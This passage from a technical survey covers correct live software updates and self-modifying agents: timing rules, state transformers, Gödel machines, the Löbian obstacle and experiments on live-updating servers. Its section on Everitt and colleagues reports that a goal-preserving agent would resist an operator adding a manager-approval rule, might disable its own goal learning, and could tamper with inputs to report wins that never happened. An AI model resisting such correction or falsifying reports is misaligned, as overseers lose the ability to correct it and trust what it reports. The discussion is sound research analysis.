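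An and colleagues model the environment explicitly. They compare an update to a change of players mid-game. The new player doesn't need to know the old player's strategy, but must continue from the position that earlier moves produced. Their definition uses a model of the program, a model of its environment and a list of requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "every call eventually gets a reply". An update is correct if, after it, the program and the environment never deadlock and always meet the new requirements.

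In one of their examples, a client requests data from a server and displays it, and the new version of the client also logs the request. An update that takes effect after the request but before the display skips the log entry. This is correct if the only requirement is that the client eventually displays the data. With the same code and timing, the update is incorrect if the client must also log the request before displaying the data.

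A program usually can't observe the state of its environment, so An and colleagues generate a monitor that infers it from recent events, such as token verification. If the models are accurate, the monitor never allows an update at an unsafe moment. However, it can miss safe moments, and it doesn't guarantee that the update will ever happen.

### When the specification changes too

A new release may change what a program is supposed to do while the program still has obligations under the old rules. *Synthesizing Dynamically Updating Controllers from Changes in Scenario-based Specifications* (Ghezzi, Greenyer and Panzica La Manna, 2012) defines correct updates relative to such a change and shows how to generate a controller (the software that chooses a system's actions) that adopts the new behaviour as soon as possible. *Formalizing correctness criteria of dynamic updates derived from specification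 changes* (La Manna, Greenyer and colleagues, 2013) examines when a system can safely abandon its current obligations, and concludes that stricter and looser versions of the original criterion both have uses.

In some cases neither the old nor the new specification is adequate during the changeover. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes* (Nahabedian, Braberman et al., 2019) describes a hospital where a new regulation forbids doctors to prescribe medicine while new test results are waiting for examination. The old system didn't record whether results had arrived. If the hospital switches a patient's case straight to the matching point in the new system, that system will treat the case as having no results waiting, even if some are, and the doctor may prescribe without seeing them. A safer changeover requires someone to examine any available tests first. The old rules contain no such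 step, and the new rules allow it only after the system has recorded the arrival of results.

Their definition therefore allows a gap between the two specifications. The controller must satisfy the old goal $G$ until an event called $\mathit{stopOld}$, and the new goal $G'$ from an event called $\mathit{startNew}$ onwards. A separate transition requirement $T_r$ applies throughout. Once the change begins, both events must eventually occur.

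People must first supply both specifications, each with a model of the environment, a goal and a list of the events that the controller can control. They must also supply the transition requirement, $T_r$, and a mapping between the states of the old environment and those of the new one. An algorithm then looks for a controller that carries out the change. This controller can steer the system towards a safe state. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues write in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers* that earlier methods assumed the system would get there unaided. The algorithm cannot discover that unexamined tests are dangerous, so someone who knows the hospital has to write that into $T_r$.

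### The state transformer for the ledger

A state transformer can be wrong even when no type changes. *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, 2012) gives the example of a thermostat that stores its target temperature as a number, in Fahrenheit in the old version and in Celsius in the new one. The transformer has to subtract 32 and divide by 1.8. If the programmer forgets this conversion, a target of 68 °F becomes 68 °C, and type checking doesn't catch the error.

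The ledger in the invoice example does change its type, because each record gains a currency. The simplest transformer fills in a default:

```python
def convert(r):
    return NewRecord(r.supplier, r.amount, "EUR", r.due)
```

This passes the type check. Suppose the 111 records in euros add up to €222,000 and the nine in pounds add up to £18,000. After the update, the ledger shows €240,000 and no pounds. At 1.15 euros to the pound, the nine invoices are worth €20,700, so the total should be €242,700, which is €2,700 more than the ledger shows.

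This update counts as correct under several of the definitions above. A fresh copy of the new ledger could hold exactly these records if someone had typed "EUR" each time, so the update satisfies reachability. It would also satisfy a client-oriented specification that asserted only that suppliers, amounts and due dates survive.

Backward compatibility does worse, because it can favour the faulty transformer. The old ledger added up bare numbers and got 240,000. If the old program is its own specification, that total is correct, so the default transformer, which preserves it, would be correct and one that led to 242,700 would be faulty.

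Converting the records back to the old format wouldn't expose the error either. Giuffrida, Iorgulescu and colleagues (2013), in *Back to the Future*, built a system that transfers a program's state to the new version, transfers it back to a copy of the old one, and compares the result with the original. If the states differ, or if a transfer crashes or hangs, the old version resumes where it left off. This catches many memory errors without any specification. They point out that it misses errors of meaning, such as an update that renumbers a program's error codes with a transformer that leaves the stored codes alone. The stored codes are then wrong for the new version, but they come back unchanged, so the comparison finds no difference. The ledger's default would also pass, because converting the records back drops the currency and leaves the original three fields.

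A better transformer has to look outside the old ledger:

```python
def convert(r, invoices):
    found = {i.currency for i in invoices
             if (i.supplier, i.amount, i.due)
             == (r.supplier, r.amount, r.due)}
    if len(found) != 1:
        raise NeedsReview(r)
    return NewRecord(r.supplier, r.amount, found.pop(), r.due)
```

The old records have no invoice number, so the function matches them to invoices by supplier, amount and due date. If it finds no match, or matching invoices in different currencies, it stops, and the harness should keep the old ledger until a person has settled the matter. The condition that this version meets and the default breaks is

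$$\text{for every record } r:\quad \mathrm{currency}(\mathrm{convert}(r)) = \text{the currency printed on the invoice for } r.$$

Neither version of the ledger's code contains that condition. It comes from someone who knows what the currency field is for.

All the definitions assume that someone can state, independently of the program, what the new version should do. Hayden and colleagues need assertions, An and colleagues need requirements, and Bloom needs the specification that clients rely on. Reachability is a useful standard only if the new version behaves correctly from a fresh start, even though it appears to need only the two programs. Shen and Bazzi likewise depend on the old version having been correct until the update. An accountant could state what the new version of the ledger should do, but nobody has done this for the urgency scorer.

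## Formal models of an agent that changes itself

So far, the definitions of a correct update assume a judge outside the program, such as a programmer who compares two versions and decides whether to install the new one. When an agent replaces its own parts, it makes that decision itself, and it may also replace the parts it uses to decide.

### Tools and policies that come and go

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) models a harness that adds and removes tools, service providers and policies while it runs. An action theory is a logical description of what actions do. It lists the facts that can change (called fluents), the possible actions, and the causal laws that connect them. These lists usually stay fixed while the world changes, but Ji adds actions that change the lists.

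A module $M$ consists of fluents and actions, the laws that govern them, and an initializer, which gives the permitted starting values of the fluents that the module introduces. A configuration is a pair $\langle K, s \rangle$. Here $K$ is the set of active modules, and $s$ gives a truth value to every fluent that those modules or a permanent core declare. The pair resembles the earlier pair of state and code, with $K$ in place of the code. An action $a$ leads from one configuration to another:

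$$\langle K, s \rangle \xrightarrow{\;a\;} \langle K', s' \rangle, \qquad K' = \begin{cases} K \cup \{M\} & \text{if } a = \mathrm{load}(M) \\ K \setminus \{M\} & \text{if } a = \mathrm{unload}(M) \\ K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In Ji's model, when a step changes $K$, the laws active before the step determine whether the action may happen and what it does directly, while the laws active afterwards determine which resulting states are possible. A new module therefore can't forbid its own loading, but it can rule out every outcome of that loading. Ji gives the example of a policy module whose only law excludes states in which the task is finished. If the task is already finished, no law blocks the loading, but no permitted state can follow it.

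Fluents that exist before and after a step keep their values unless a law changes them, and new fluents get theirs from the initializer. Reloading a module therefore amounts to restarting it. In another of Ji's examples, an agent loads a calculator, registers it, computes 23 × 17 and stores the answer, 391. If the harness then unloads and reloads the calculator, the calculator is unregistered and has no stored answer.

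The order of operations therefore matters for the invoice agent's ledger. Suppose the old and new ledgers are two modules, and the 120 entries are fluents that belong to the old one. If the harness unloads the old ledger first, the entries disappear before the new ledger's initializer can read them. If it loads the new ledger first, the initializer can read the old entries and act as a state transformer. But both ledgers are then active until the harness unloads the old one, which deletes anything the agent wrote there after the initializer copied the entries. The model also permits an initializer that writes "EUR" in every record.

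Ji proves that some additions leave existing behaviour unchanged. The simplest case is a module that shares no fluents or actions with the active ones, has a workable starting state, and triggers no existing side effects when it loads. Let $\mathrm{Succ}_K(s,a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$, and let $u$ be the state $s$ with the new module's fluents added. For every existing action except loading and unloading,

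$$\{\, v|_{\text{old}} : v \in \mathrm{Succ}_{K \cup \{M\}}(u, a) \,\} = \mathrm{Succ}_K(s, a),$$

where $v|_{\text{old}}$ is the part of $v$ that concerns the old fluents. The same equation holds for a module that reads existing fluents, provided that it changes only its own, places no constraint on the others and blocks no existing action. A tool that totals the ledger's payments by month could qualify. The theorems don't cover the new ledger or the new scorer, because they concern additions and a replacement also removes something.

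Another theorem gives conditions under which the harness can load two modules in either order and reach the same set of final configurations. Separate fluents and actions don't guarantee this, because one module's initializer may read values that the other module introduces.

Ji compared the model with three real harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands. The harnesses carried out 61 of 76 attempted operations and refused the other 15, and the model predicted every outcome. One test used a DeepSeek plugin that blocks the agent from changing a file unless the agent has seen the current version. After the file was changed from outside, the harness refused the agent's next write until the agent reread the file. With the plugin unloaded, a similar write succeeded and overwrote an outside change. When Ji reloaded the plugin, the plugin's record of what the agent had read was empty, so the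 harness refused the next write.

These tests show that the notation can describe such changes accurately, but not that a designer would write the right laws for an unfamiliar harness. Ji points out that formal checks cannot establish that a set of laws matches the software. Computing time is another limit. A computer can quickly check a fully specified step, but deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. In one family of artificial tests, planning with 64 tools took a median of 195 seconds, and every run with 128 tools exceeded the 20-minute limit.

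Ji's agent can change which modules are active, but the catalogue of modules and the laws inside them stay fixed, so it can't load a tool it has just written unless someone declared that tool in advance. Each step also contains only one action, so the model has no built-in way to represent a call that is still running when a component is removed. A designer can represent such a call with separate start and finish actions, but must then also supply the timing rules.

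### A machine that proves its own updates

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change any of its software, including the part that approves changes. According to *Gödel Machines*, it rewrites its code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, which may be quite ordinary, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes).

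The searcher systematically generates pairs of a proof and a program. It stops when it finds a program $p$ with a proof that

$$u(\text{run } p \text{ now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and continue searching}),$$

where $u$ is expected utility. The machine then runs $p$, which carries out the rewrite. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's claim that each rewrite is globally optimal: the machine has already proved that waiting for an alternative isn't worthwhile. *2006* (2007), an essay by Schmidhuber, notes that this applies even to a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

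For a live update, one such proof would cover fit, timing and data conversion together. If the invoice agent swapped its ledger halfway through a payment, or labelled nine sterling invoices as euros, its expected utility would presumably fall, and a correct proof would have to account for that. The machine keeps its present code until it finds a proof, so it doesn't need to decide whether every possible update is valid, which Gupta and colleagues showed to be impossible. It may miss good updates, but it will not accept a bad one if its axioms are true.

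The result depends heavily on those axioms. To approve a new urgency scorer, the agent would need to prove how a trained network will score unseen invoices and what will happen when particular suppliers are paid late. Nobody has axioms for such a proof. Practical systems use benchmark tests or statistical guarantees instead.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is true of people who must prove usefulness from the same axioms, but an engineer can also run an experiment, or adopt a new assumption and accept the risk that it is wrong.

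The initial utility function acts as the machine's specification. The machine can rewrite even this function, but only if it first proves that the change is useful "according to the present utility function" (Schmidhuber, quoted in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, 2011).

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A rewrite usually leaves some proof searcher in place to choose later rewrites. To approve the rewrite, the machine has to reason about decisions that the new version will base on proofs that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the resulting difficulty, now called the Löbian obstacle, in work on tiling agents. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent tiles if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

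Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show the obstacle in an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe fallback policy $f$ and an untrusted component called the suggester. After an observation $o$, the suggester may propose an action $a$ along with a proof, in a formal system $S$, that

$$\mathrm{EU}(o, a) \geq \mathrm{EU}(o, f(o)),$$

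where $\mathrm{EU}$ is expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action $a$. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

An outside observer can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. It takes a different action only with a proof in $S$ that the action is at least as good, and whatever $S$ proves is true.

Now suppose that action $a$ builds a successor with the same design, an equally good or better fallback, and a formal system $S'$. The agent needs to repeat the outsider's argument inside $S$. It can establish most of the steps by reading the successor's code, which shows that the successor acts only on valid proofs. The remaining step is that whatever $S'$ proves is true. Writing $\Box_{S'}\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is provable in $S'$", the agent needs

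$$S \vdash \Box_{S'}\varphi \to \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ that the successor might rely on. The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". If the agent already had the successor's proof, it could simply check it. The general principle is necessary because the agent has to approve the successor before seeing its proofs.

The natural choice is to let the successor use the same system, so that $S' = S$. Löb's theorem rules this out. It applies to any formal system that contains basic arithmetic and can describe its own proofs:

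$$\text{if } S \vdash \Box_S\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi.$$

So $S$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability:

1. Construct $L$ so that $S$ proves $L \leftrightarrow (\Box_S L \to \varphi)$. Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. If $L$ is provable, then so is $\Box_S L \to \varphi$. The fact that $L$ is provable is itself provable, so $\varphi$ is provable as well. All this reasoning can take place inside $S$, which gives $S \vdash \Box_S L \to \Box_S\varphi$.
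3. Combine this with the assumption $S \vdash \Box_S\varphi \to \varphi$ to get $S \vdash \Box_S L \to \varphi$.
4. By step 1, this statement is equivalent to $L$, so $S \vdash L$, and therefore $S \vdash \Box_S L$.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $S \vdash \varphi$.

If $S$ could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove any statement $\varphi$, including $0 = 1$. $S$ would then be inconsistent, and the agent could prove that any rewrite was an improvement. If $S$ is a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it lacks this principle, so the agent can't use the argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

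### Putting the work off forever

The difficulty goes beyond the technicalities of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is met if anyone or anything ever presses a button. At each step the agent can press it or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves the agent exactly as it was. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

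In the procrastination paradox, an agent that needs a button pressed trusts its successor to press it, and each successor does the same, so the button is never pressed. An agent using ZFC avoids this because it can't endorse its successor's reasoning, so it presses the button itself. That inability is the Löbian obstacle, and any solution to it must also avoid the paradox. A system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proof with probabilities runs into almost the same paradox.

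Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a simple partial solution. Let $S_0$ be ZFC, and let each $S_{n+1}$ be $S_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $S_n$ proves is true. An agent using $S_7$ can approve a successor using $S_6$, which can approve one using $S_5$. After seven rewrites the agent is using $S_0$ and can't approve another successor this way.

A more promising solution uses an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each rewrite moves the agent from $S_n$ to $S_{n+1}$, so it never runs out of rewrites. $S_n$ proves that what $S_{n+1}$ proves is true, but only for statements of the form "for every time $t$, a certain checkable condition holds", such as "up to time $t$, the agent has not paid any invoice twice". Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of discounted utilities in this form. The goal in the button example, that the button gets pressed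 at some time, doesn't have this form.

### When the judge stays outside

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in an ordinary live update. An operator who approves a new ledger doesn't need the ledger's own reasoning to certify it, and can rely on stronger assumptions than the software uses, just as $S_1$ can certify $S_0$. The update also doesn't replace the operator, who can apply the same specification to every later version.

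Replacing the invoice agent's ledger or scorer wouldn't raise the obstacle either, as long as a separate part of the harness approves the change. The obstacle would arise if the agent replaced the part that approves changes and had to justify trusting the new one's future decisions. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a LessWrong post about research on tiling agents, would prefer to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the AI becomes very powerful. Current self-modifying agents often have something similar. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents described earlier both keep a fixed evaluator. The drawback is that the agent can't correct mistakes in the fixed part.

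Current agents don't choose their updates by formal proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect it to be useful when an agent needs very high confidence in its next version's source code. They also expect similar problems to reappear in other forms. The button example gives them some support, because it requires only an agent that relies on its successor's judgement and has no reason to act now.

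### Judging a change by present goals

An agent that reasons perfectly about its successor still needs a standard for judging it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examine which standards are safe when the agent can change its own goals. At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use next. They compare three ways of valuing the future.

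A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that it will follow the new policy after it modifies itself.

Suppose the invoice agent earns 0.8 points per step for paying invoices promptly, and multiplies each later step's points by a further 0.9 because it values the near future more. If it does not modify itself, its future is worth $0.8/(1 - 0.9) = 8$. It could instead do the same work on this step but replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its successor would have no reason to pay invoices promptly, and might earn only 0.1 points per step by the original measure.

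| Agent | Utility function used | Policy expected to act | Value of making the change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | $8$ | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Future | $0.8 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.7$ | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns the maximum is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent doesn't see that a self-modification will affect its later actions, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later adopts will act as well as the first one would have, by the original utility function. In symbols, for every history $h$ that actually occurs,

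$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h)),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy in use at step $t$ and $Q_1(h,a)$ is the realistic value of taking action $a$ after $h$, by the first utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a faster version of the same code. Hibbard had earlier shown that an optimal agent need not modify itself if it changes only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that all optimal realistic policies are safe in this sense, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

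The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, which is a strong assumption for any agent that rewrites a learned part. It covers changes to the utility function and the policy, but not tampering with the information the utility function receives. In the example of a chess-playing agent, a realistic agent wouldn't replace its goal with one that is always satisfied, but it might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

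A realistic agent also protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the company tries to add a rule that payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval to an agent whose utility depends only on prompt payment. The update makes things worse by the agent's present goal, so the agent has a reason to resist it, whereas an old ledger can't resist being replaced. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent may also switch off its own exploration or the process by which it learns its goals.

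### Moving a goal into a new model of the world

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still be unable to apply it after an update. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to states of its world-model, or ontology. If the agent replaces that model, the old utility function may be undefined in the new one. For example, a goal defined by the movement of atoms has no obvious meaning in a quantum model that doesn't include atoms. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists these ontological crises among the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model.

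Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem because their utility functions depend only on the agent's actions and perceptions, which a new world-model leaves unchanged. De Blanc considers this approach unsatisfactory. Designers usually care about the world itself, and an agent may learn to manipulate a signal about the world.

De Blanc's solution is a kind of state transfer for goals, but the map runs in the opposite direction from a state transformer. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ the utility function on $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $F$ from $O_1$ to $O_0$. The agent can then value a new state by finding the old state it corresponds to:

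$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = U(F(x)).$$

$F$ may assign probabilities to several old states, in which case the new utility is the average.

Each model has a finite number of states. A matrix $P^a$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc also uses a map $G$ from the old model to the new one, and chooses $F$ and $G$ together so that each model can imitate the other. This means minimising

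$$\sum_a D(P_1^a \,\|\, G P_0^a F) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 F) + \sum_a D(P_0^a \,\|\, F P_1^a G) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 G).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly the second distribution approximates the first, from zero when they are identical to infinity when the second rules out an outcome that the first allows. The term $G P_0^a F$ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the action there, and translates the prediction back.

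An invented example with two states shows how the method works. A payment account is in either euro mode or pound mode, and a button switches between them. A screen displays the current mode. The agent's utility is 1 in euro mode and 0 in pound mode. Its new world-model has states $x$ and $y$, with the screen showing "EUR" in $x$ and "GBP" in $y$. In both models the button swaps the two states, so

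$$P_0 = P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_0 = A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $F$ matches $x$ with euro mode and $y$ with pound mode, all the predictions agree and the total divergence is zero. The crossed match predicts the button correctly but the screen wrongly, so its divergence is infinite. The method picks the first match and gives $x$ a utility of 1, as it should.

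Now suppose the screen is blank in both models. Both matches have zero divergence, because each predicts everything correctly, but one makes the agent seek $x$ and the other $y$. A compromise that maps each new state to both old states with equal probability does worse, with a divergence of about 2.8. The method therefore ranks both matches above the compromise but gives no basis for choosing between them. The names of the states can't be used to choose, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models.

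In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a search from ten random starting points and found several locally best solutions. The best of them matched the new right end with the old one, so the goal carried over sensibly.

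The same solution split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. This didn't affect a goal at the end of the corridor. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the map would have given the second place in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle place a utility of 0.503. Whether the middle place should get half the value, or any, depends on why someone wanted the agent to stand in the old second place, and neither model contains that information.

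De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also requires the agent's actions and observations to stay the same, so it doesn't cover an agent that gains a new tool along with its new world-model.

Converting the goal back to the old model wouldn't expose a wrong choice. In the blank-screen example, the crossed match swaps the two modes, so applying it in reverse restores the original utility function exactly. The ledger's default currency passed a round-trip test in the same way. The agent would need outside evidence here too, such as a bank statement showing which currency the account used while it was in state $x$.

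## Experiments on live updates to ordinary servers

The debate over timing rules was mostly qualitative until Hayden and colleagues tested the rules on three servers written in C: OpenSSH (remote login), vsftpd (file transfer) and ngIRCd (chat). Eleven consecutive releases of OpenSSH, nine of vsftpd and eight of ngIRCd gave them 25 updates. The smallest changed six functions and the largest more than 250.

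### An update before every function call

Each experiment started from an ordinary system test, such as logging in and downloading a file, that both versions of the server should pass when started fresh. The researchers ran the test on the old version and applied the update just before the first function call. They ran it again with the update just before the second call, and so on through the last call. A run failed if the test reported an error, the server stopped unexpectedly, or the run took over ten seconds longer than it had without the update.

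This procedure gives 14.2 million tests, which is too many to run, but most of them are redundant. If an update changes nothing that a call uses, applying it just before the call has the same result as applying it just after. The researchers ran one test from each group of equivalent moments, which eliminated 95% of the tests for OpenSSH, 96% for vsftpd and 87% for ngIRCd. The remaining OpenSSH tests still took about 600 hours of processor time. The results below are scaled up to the full set.

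| Timing rule | Moments permitted | Failures | Share of all tests | Share of permitted moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 million | 1.87 million | 13% | 13% |
| Con-freeness | 5.13 million | 49,075 | 0.34% | 0.96% |
| Activeness safety | 2.95 million | 495 | 0.003% | 0.017% |
| Hand-chosen points in event loops | 11,360 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Hayden and colleagues report failures as a share of all tests. An operator would care more about the last column, which gives the risk of failure when the rule allows an update. That risk is about 1 in 100 for con-freeness and 1 in 6,000 for activeness safety. Both measures are based on function calls, not seconds. A server makes many calls while starting up and almost none while waiting for a client, so 13% isn't the chance that an update at a random time of day would fail.

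The safer rules permit updates at fewer moments. According to the paper, con-freeness allowed updates at 68% of the moments when one would have worked, activeness safety at 59%, and the hand-chosen points at 0.14%. The paper's counts for each update add up to lower shares (41%, 24% and 0.09%), though the order is the same. The tiny share for hand-chosen points hardly matters because a server returns to the top of its loop so often. Most passes through the loop took under a millisecond, and the longest took three seconds, in an OpenSSH test that made the server sleep.

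The absence of failures at the hand-chosen moments does not seem to be luck, even though there were so few of these moments. For the update on which activeness safety did worst, 380 of the 21,343 moments it permitted led to a failure. At that rate, the 782 hand-chosen moments for the same update would have produced about 14 failures.

### Where the failures clustered

Most failures came from a few updates. One OpenSSH update accounted for 91% of the failures under con-freeness, and another for 380 of the 495 under activeness safety. Larger updates generally failed more often, but one vsftpd update that changed only ten functions and one type caused 93% of that server's failures when no rule was in force. The seven updates that changed no types or function signatures (the kinds of values a function accepts and returns) produced a total of three failures in 3.6 million tests, even with no rule.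 Among the failures the researchers examined individually, type errors were the most common cause. Many failures also occurred while a server was starting up or moving from one loop to another.

In one of the failures that con-freeness did not prevent, the update caused a step to be skipped, rather than repeated as in the double count described earlier. In the old vsftpd, the function that receives an uploaded file also sends the client a success code. In the new version, its caller sends the code. If the update takes effect after the old caller has started but before it calls the receiving function, neither function sends the code, and the client waits until the transfer times out. Activeness safety blocks the update at that point because the caller is still running.

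One failure under activeness safety resulted from restructuring the code to make the rule usable. A new OpenSSH release sets a pointer during startup that the old release set later, just before its main loop. An update between those two places leaves the pointer unset, and the server crashes. Activeness safety should forbid this, because the startup function has changed and is still running. But the researchers had moved the startup code into a separate function, which had already returned by the time of the update. The changed code was no longer on the stack, so the rule allowed the update.

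Another OpenSSH failure involves a packet that the server sends to the client and later gets back. The new version expects extra counts in the packet and can't read one from the old version. A state transformer can't fix the old packet because that packet is on the client's machine.

All three servers are single-threaded, and the tests exercised about 45% of the lines of code in OpenSSH and about 60% in vsftpd and ngIRCd. The tests omitted encrypted connections in vsftpd, links between ngIRCd servers, and most error handling. Each test had to work on both the old and new versions, so the study provides little evidence about updates that arrive while a client is using a feature that the new version adds or removes. The tests checked what a client could see, so they would miss a wrong total in a log unless a test read the log.

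### Transferring state automatically

Even a well-timed update needs a state transformer. These are laborious to write in C because the data is full of pointers, which hold the memory addresses of other data. If a record moves or grows, every pointer to it has to change. In *Safe and Automated State Transfer for Secure and Reliable Live Update*, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum describe a framework that automates most of this work.

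During compilation, the framework records the name and type of each global variable and each place where the program allocates memory. At update time, it starts the new version as a separate process while the old one waits. It pairs variables by name and dynamically allocated objects by the place in the code that created them. It then copies the data field by field, allowing for fields the programmer has added, removed or reordered. For each pointer, it finds the new process's counterpart of the object the pointer refers to and writes that counterpart's address. It checks the pointers before and after the transfer. If anything goes wrong, it discards the new process and the old one resumes.

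Some cases still need a programmer. C allows an address to be stored as an ordinary integer, and no analysis can reliably tell such an address from a number. The programmer must also provide instructions for renamed variables and changes of meaning.

Giuffrida, Kuijsten and Tanenbaum (2013), in *Safe and Automatic Live Update for Operating Systems*, used this approach in PROTEOS, an experimental operating system made of 22 separate processes. They picked 50 real updates at random from more than two years of development and installed each one while the system was running benchmarks. The updates changed 14,573 lines of code but needed only 265 lines of hand-written transfer code and 14 source annotations. The median update took 272 milliseconds. Four updates failed on the first attempt because of pointer errors in the transfer code. The framework detected all four failures and restored the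 old version each time.

By default, PROTEOS updates a process at the top of its event loop, when it is not handling a message. A programmer can also supply a state filter, a condition on the program's data that must hold before the update begins. For a change to the interface between the network software and its drivers, the filter required that no writes be pending. Only four of the 50 updates needed a filter.

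The round-trip test described earlier, which converts the state forwards and back, makes transfers safer. Giuffrida and colleagues tried it on 40 updates to Apache httpd, nginx, vsftpd and OpenSSH, which changed 40,725 lines in total. Programmers wrote 793 lines to convert state forwards and an optional 299 to convert it back. The researchers then planted random faults in the transfer code for vsftpd and ran 2,500 updates. The system caught and reversed 1,967 failed updates. The other 533 succeeded, and the ones the researchers sampled had faults that were harmless or never took effect. In 471 runs with a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory), only the comparison of states revealed the damage.

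These results are strong for the planted faults, which were memory errors and wrong branches. The experiment doesn't measure how often the system catches semantic errors.

### Running both versions side by side

The systems above discard the old process once the new one takes over, so if the update goes wrong an hour later, there is no old process to switch back to. Giuffrida and colleagues note that an operator could install the old version as another live update, but only with code that converts the state back to the old format. *Mvedsua* (Pina, Andronidis and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps both versions running for a while.

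Mvedsua copies the running server. The original (the leader) continues to serve clients while the copy (the follower) installs the update. The leader records its system calls (requests to the operating system, such as reading from a network connection) and their results in a buffer. After updating, the follower works through the record. When it tries to read a request, it receives the data that the leader read. When it tries to send a reply, Mvedsua compares the reply with the leader's instead of sending it. Once the operator trusts the new version, the two swap roles, and the operator later shuts the old version down.

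Two versions of a program rarely behave identically, so a programmer declares the expected differences as rewrite rules. Some differences are superficial. For example, one release of Redis makes two system calls in the opposite order, and a rule lets Mvedsua accept either order.

New features need more care. Pina and colleagues describe a key-value store whose new version adds a command, `PUT-number`, that stores a value and marks it as a number. The old version rejects the command. If the follower accepted it, the follower would hold an entry that the leader lacked, and a later request for that entry would get two different answers. The programmer therefore writes a rule that turns the follower's copy of the command into an invalid one, so that both versions reject it. The aim is that after every command $i$,

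$$s'_i = T(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the leader's state, $s'_i$ is the follower's and $T$ is the state transformer. The follower is then always in the state that an update at that moment would have produced.

Mvedsua rolls back if the update fails, if the new version crashes, or if the new version's system calls differ from the old version's in a way that no rule covers. It rolls back by stopping the new version. Clients lose nothing, because the old version, as leader, has handled every request. If the old version crashes instead, the new one takes over.

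The updates needed few rules. Thirteen updates to vsftpd needed eleven, three updates to Redis needed one, and two updates to Memcached, another key-value store, needed none, though Memcached needed 114 lines of code changes per version. The servers slowed by 3–9% in normal operation and by 25–52% while both versions were running. In a test on Redis with a million entries, an ordinary live update made one request wait about five seconds. With a large enough buffer, Mvedsua reduced the longest wait to 117 milliseconds, close to the 100 milliseconds measured with no update. With a small buffer, the leader had to stop once the buffer was full, and the wait rose to seven seconds.

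Pina and colleagues also tested Mvedsua on three errors. It recovered from a Redis release that crashed on a certain command and from a Memcached transformer that freed memory still in use. For a timing error in Memcached, it retried the update every half-second and succeeded within eight retries. Tests on three chosen errors show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it detects errors.

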